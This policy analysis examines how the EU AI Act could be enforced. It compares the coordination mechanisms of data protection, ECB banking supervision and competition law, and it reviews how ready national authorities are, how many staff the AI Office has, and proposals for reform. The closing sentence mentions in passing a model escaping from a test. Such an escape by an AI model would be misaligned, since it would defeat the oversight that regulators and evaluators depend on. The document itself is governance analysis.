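Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the lead authority in a cross-border case sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a relevant and reasoned objection, the European Data Protection Board decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within one or two months, and the lead authority must follow that decision. Novelli and colleagues point out that this power became critical in disputes over how Ireland's authority handled large technology companies, and that the AI Board has no comparable power.

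The one-stop shop is slow. An Austrian campaign group, noyb, filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the Irish authority did not announce its final decisions until January 2023. Most of that time passed before the European Data Protection Board became involved. From April 2027, new procedural rules will generally limit investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases.

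In banking, the ECB leads supervision through a joint supervisory team for each of the roughly 110 largest banks in the euro area. Each team combines ECB and national supervisors' staff under an ECB coordinator, who usually comes from a different country than the bank. The team proposes decisions to the ECB's Supervisory Board, where the national supervisors have votes. The Governing Council then has at most ten working days to object, and otherwise the decision stands. The banks pay for this supervision through fees. Because the team follows its bank continuously and reviews its capital needs every year, there is often no "case" to open or close.

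In competition law, the Commission and the national authorities share the power to enforce the same EU rules, and they form a network to divide the work. A national authority tells the Commission when it begins to investigate, and sends the Commission its planned decision at least 30 days before adopting it. If the Commission opens its own proceedings, the national authorities lose their power to act on that case. Before the Commission finds an infringement, it must consult a committee of national authorities and take the utmost account of their opinion. Cases can still be very slow. The Commission opened its investigation into Google's shopping service in November 2010 and did not fine the company until June 2017.

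| | Data protection | Banking (largest banks) | Competition | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Authority of the company's main EU establishment | ECB | Whichever authority is best placed, unless the Commission takes the case | AI Office |
| Who decides a dispute | European Data Protection Board | ECB, after a vote that includes national supervisors | The Commission, by taking the case | Nobody below the EU courts |
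| How they share staff | Joint operations are possible but unusual | Permanent joint teams | Help with inspections | No arrangement |
| How long cases take | Often years; new limits from 2027 | Continuous supervision with a yearly review | Often years | No completed case yet |

### What would carry over to model providers

The joint supervisory team is the best fit because there are few leading model providers, they release new models often, and someone who has followed a lab for two years will notice things a newcomer would miss. A team for one lab could have a coordinator from the AI Office, an engineer from a national testing institute, someone from the authority in the country where the lab has its EU base, and a supervisor from a sector that relies heavily on the lab's models. National staff would bring knowledge of the products built on those models and return to their own institutions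 with a much better idea of what to ask.

If ten providers each needed a team of six, that would take 60 people, considerably more than the AI Office has in its safety unit. If national authorities supplied two members of each team, the Office would still have to find 40, roughly the entire unit. Teams of four might be more realistic.

Bank supervision also has three advantages over AI supervision. The ECB can pay for its teams from fees, while the AI Office depends mainly on the EU budget. National bank supervisors had decades of experience before the ECB took over in 2014, whereas some countries are still choosing their AI authority. And the AI Act lets national staff join investigations of AI systems but has no equivalent provision for models. The Commission could perhaps fill this last gap by appointing people from national institutes as independent experts for an evaluation, if they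 passed its checks.

The most useful feature to borrow from competition law is early notice. A national authority that opens a case about an AI product could send the AI Office two lines naming the product and the model inside it. The Office would then see a pattern within a few weeks instead of a year. Consultation on draft decisions would also work well for AI. If the Commission gave national authorities 30 days' notice before withdrawing a model, they could warn the hospitals and employers that depend on it. This would require an exception for emergencies and carry some risk of leaks.

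In the competition network, national authorities also keep their power until the Commission acts, so a case can continue even if the Commission does nothing. This arrangement would suit AI systems such as a lab's own hiring tool. It would be much less useful for models, because hardly any national authority could examine one alone.

Binding votes of the kind used in data protection are harder to transfer. They exist because 27 authorities of equal rank might reach 27 conclusions, but only the Commission decides on models. The choice of a lead authority by place of establishment would be a step backwards, since it would hand most of the leading American labs to one or two countries. (It can also fail altogether. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT on its own, which it could do because OpenAI then had no EU establishment and the one-stop shop did not apply.)

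### How ready the national authorities are

All of these models depend on national authorities being in place, but most member states missed the August 2025 deadline for designating them.

The European Commission listed eight single points of contact in spring 2026, but those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still awaiting final adoption at national level. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Twelve had taken partial steps, such as a draft law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither authority.

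Germany has since moved up, as its law came into force on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a 6 August report in the Danish newspaper B.T., states that the country had not yet designated a supervisor. Perhaps the 2025 law does not cover the rules that started to apply in August 2026.

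Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found 72 bodies with a role under the Act in 30 countries, including Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. About two-thirds of the countries spread the work over several existing authorities, and about a quarter concentrate it in one main body. CMS counts roughly 2,000 market surveillance authorities because it includes every authority that already checks products, even Madeira's regional inspectorate for economic activities. Hardly any of those 2,000 will ever need to ask the AI Office about a language model, but having so many authorities makes the single points of contact very important.

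Three countries illustrate the range:

- Germany gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy and post. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes the German contact point as the only one for the Commission and for other countries' contact points. For technical questions about attacks and security, the country also has the BSI, its cybersecurity agency.
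- France planned in its draft law to spread supervision over existing authorities, with the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate as coordinator. Its technical expertise is in INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and security that the government launched in 2025. INESIA brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. It can test models but does not enforce the AI Act.
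- Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, with the enterprise minister as the contact point. A new National AI Office was due to take over that role by August 2026. Because several large technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, the AI Office will need Irish help more often than most, and the necessary expertise is scattered.

In each case the contact point and the best technical experts are in different organisations. An evaluation result that the AI Office sends to the French consumer directorate may be of little use until someone passes it on to INESIA.

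Members of the AI Board also complained in March 2025 about limited resources and the difficulty of finding technical experts. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) attributes a push for single national contact points to fragmentation, limited capacity and missed deadlines. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, has mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that differences in enforcement now pose a greater challenge to the single market than differences in the rules.

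### How many people the AI Office has

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff at the end of 2024, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. He compared this with more than 150 at Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

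By mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 in late July, and Uuk reports that the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 in late September. The safety and evaluation unit figures are probably counts of the same team, made on different dates or with different rules about who belongs to it. Forkast gives roughly 165 for the whole Office in August.

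The Office has kept growing, but there is no clear sign that its safety unit, which examines models, has grown too. The Office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one staff member per company. The same staff also have to follow new models, prepare evaluations and, from December 2027, help answer national authorities within 30 days.

The EU AI Office struggles to recruit because the labs pay far more, and it also competes with the British institute for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two staff members had left for the institute, and that the institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

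### Proposals for reform

The most ambitious proposal, from Novelli and colleagues, is to take the AI Office out of the Commission and make it a separate agency with its own legal identity, like the EU's agencies for medicines and food safety. This would answer Austria's complaint that a political body should not supervise the police and the courts. They warn, however, that an agency could become isolated or drift away from EU policy. The proposal also faces a legal obstacle, because the EU's Court of Justice allows agencies to take binding decisions only within fairly precise limits, and judging whether a model's risks are acceptable involves a lot of discretion. An agency might be the right answer in ten years, but a reorganisation today would tie up the few people running the first investigations.

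They also see the AI Board's inability to correct national decisions as a gap, and worry most about governments that might misuse facial recognition. A stronger Board could prevent two countries from treating the same hiring tool in opposite ways. However, the AI Board's members represent their governments, unlike the members of the European Data Protection Board, who head independent authorities. Giving governments a binding vote on one another's enforcement could make it more political, and a government that misuses surveillance could look for allies on the Board. The power would also not affect general-purpose AI models, because there are no national enforcement decisions on them to correct.

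They also suggest a coordination hub, where all the bodies that deal with AI would meet and take decisions together. The hub would fill a gap, since no existing forum brings together ENISA, the ECB, the data protection authorities and the AI Office. But it would add another set of meetings for the same overworked people. If it took decisions, it would also need a new law specifying whose powers it was using. A small group that meets only when a serious incident affects several sectors would need fewer resources, and the AI Board could set one up as a sub-group.

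The proposal to merge the scientific panel with the advisory forum looks weaker now than when it was made. The forum includes companies with an interest in the outcome, so a merged body would have to exclude half of its members whenever it prepared an alert or questions to a lab. A merger would reduce some duplication, and the forum did start slowly. Applications closed in September 2025, and civil society groups were still complaining about the delay in April 2026, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

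A future revision could revive Parliament's rejected proposal to let national authorities step in when the AI Office does not act. The objection is that a company could face the Office and several national authorities over one chatbot. The revision could answer this objection by copying the rule from competition law that national powers end as soon as the Commission opens a case. The proposal would help only if national authorities had the staff to use their new powers.

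In the Board, some member states have called for longer consultation periods, a more coordinated approach to penalties and closer work on AI safety. None of this requires new powers, and the Commission could grant it immediately. Longer consultation would delay decisions, which is a problem when models change every few months, so it suits guidelines better than a decision about an incident.

Civil society groups have concentrated on capacity. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech report, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030. Voss had wanted more than 200 people by 2025. Expansion would cost very little compared with what the labs spend, but the Office may not be able to hire that many good people on EU salaries, and every expert who moves to Brussels is one fewer for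 a national authority. Joint teams would ease that problem because the experts could keep their jobs at home.

According to Uuk, the verification capacity that The Future Society and its partners want would cover claims about training compute and test results. It would require the same scarce engineers and much closer access to the labs' computers. Their letter also supports an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The board could have a wider reach than any EU body, since most of the labs are American. But it would need the agreement of a US administration that has so far resisted international rules, so the EU can't rely on the board being in place the next time a model escapes from a test.
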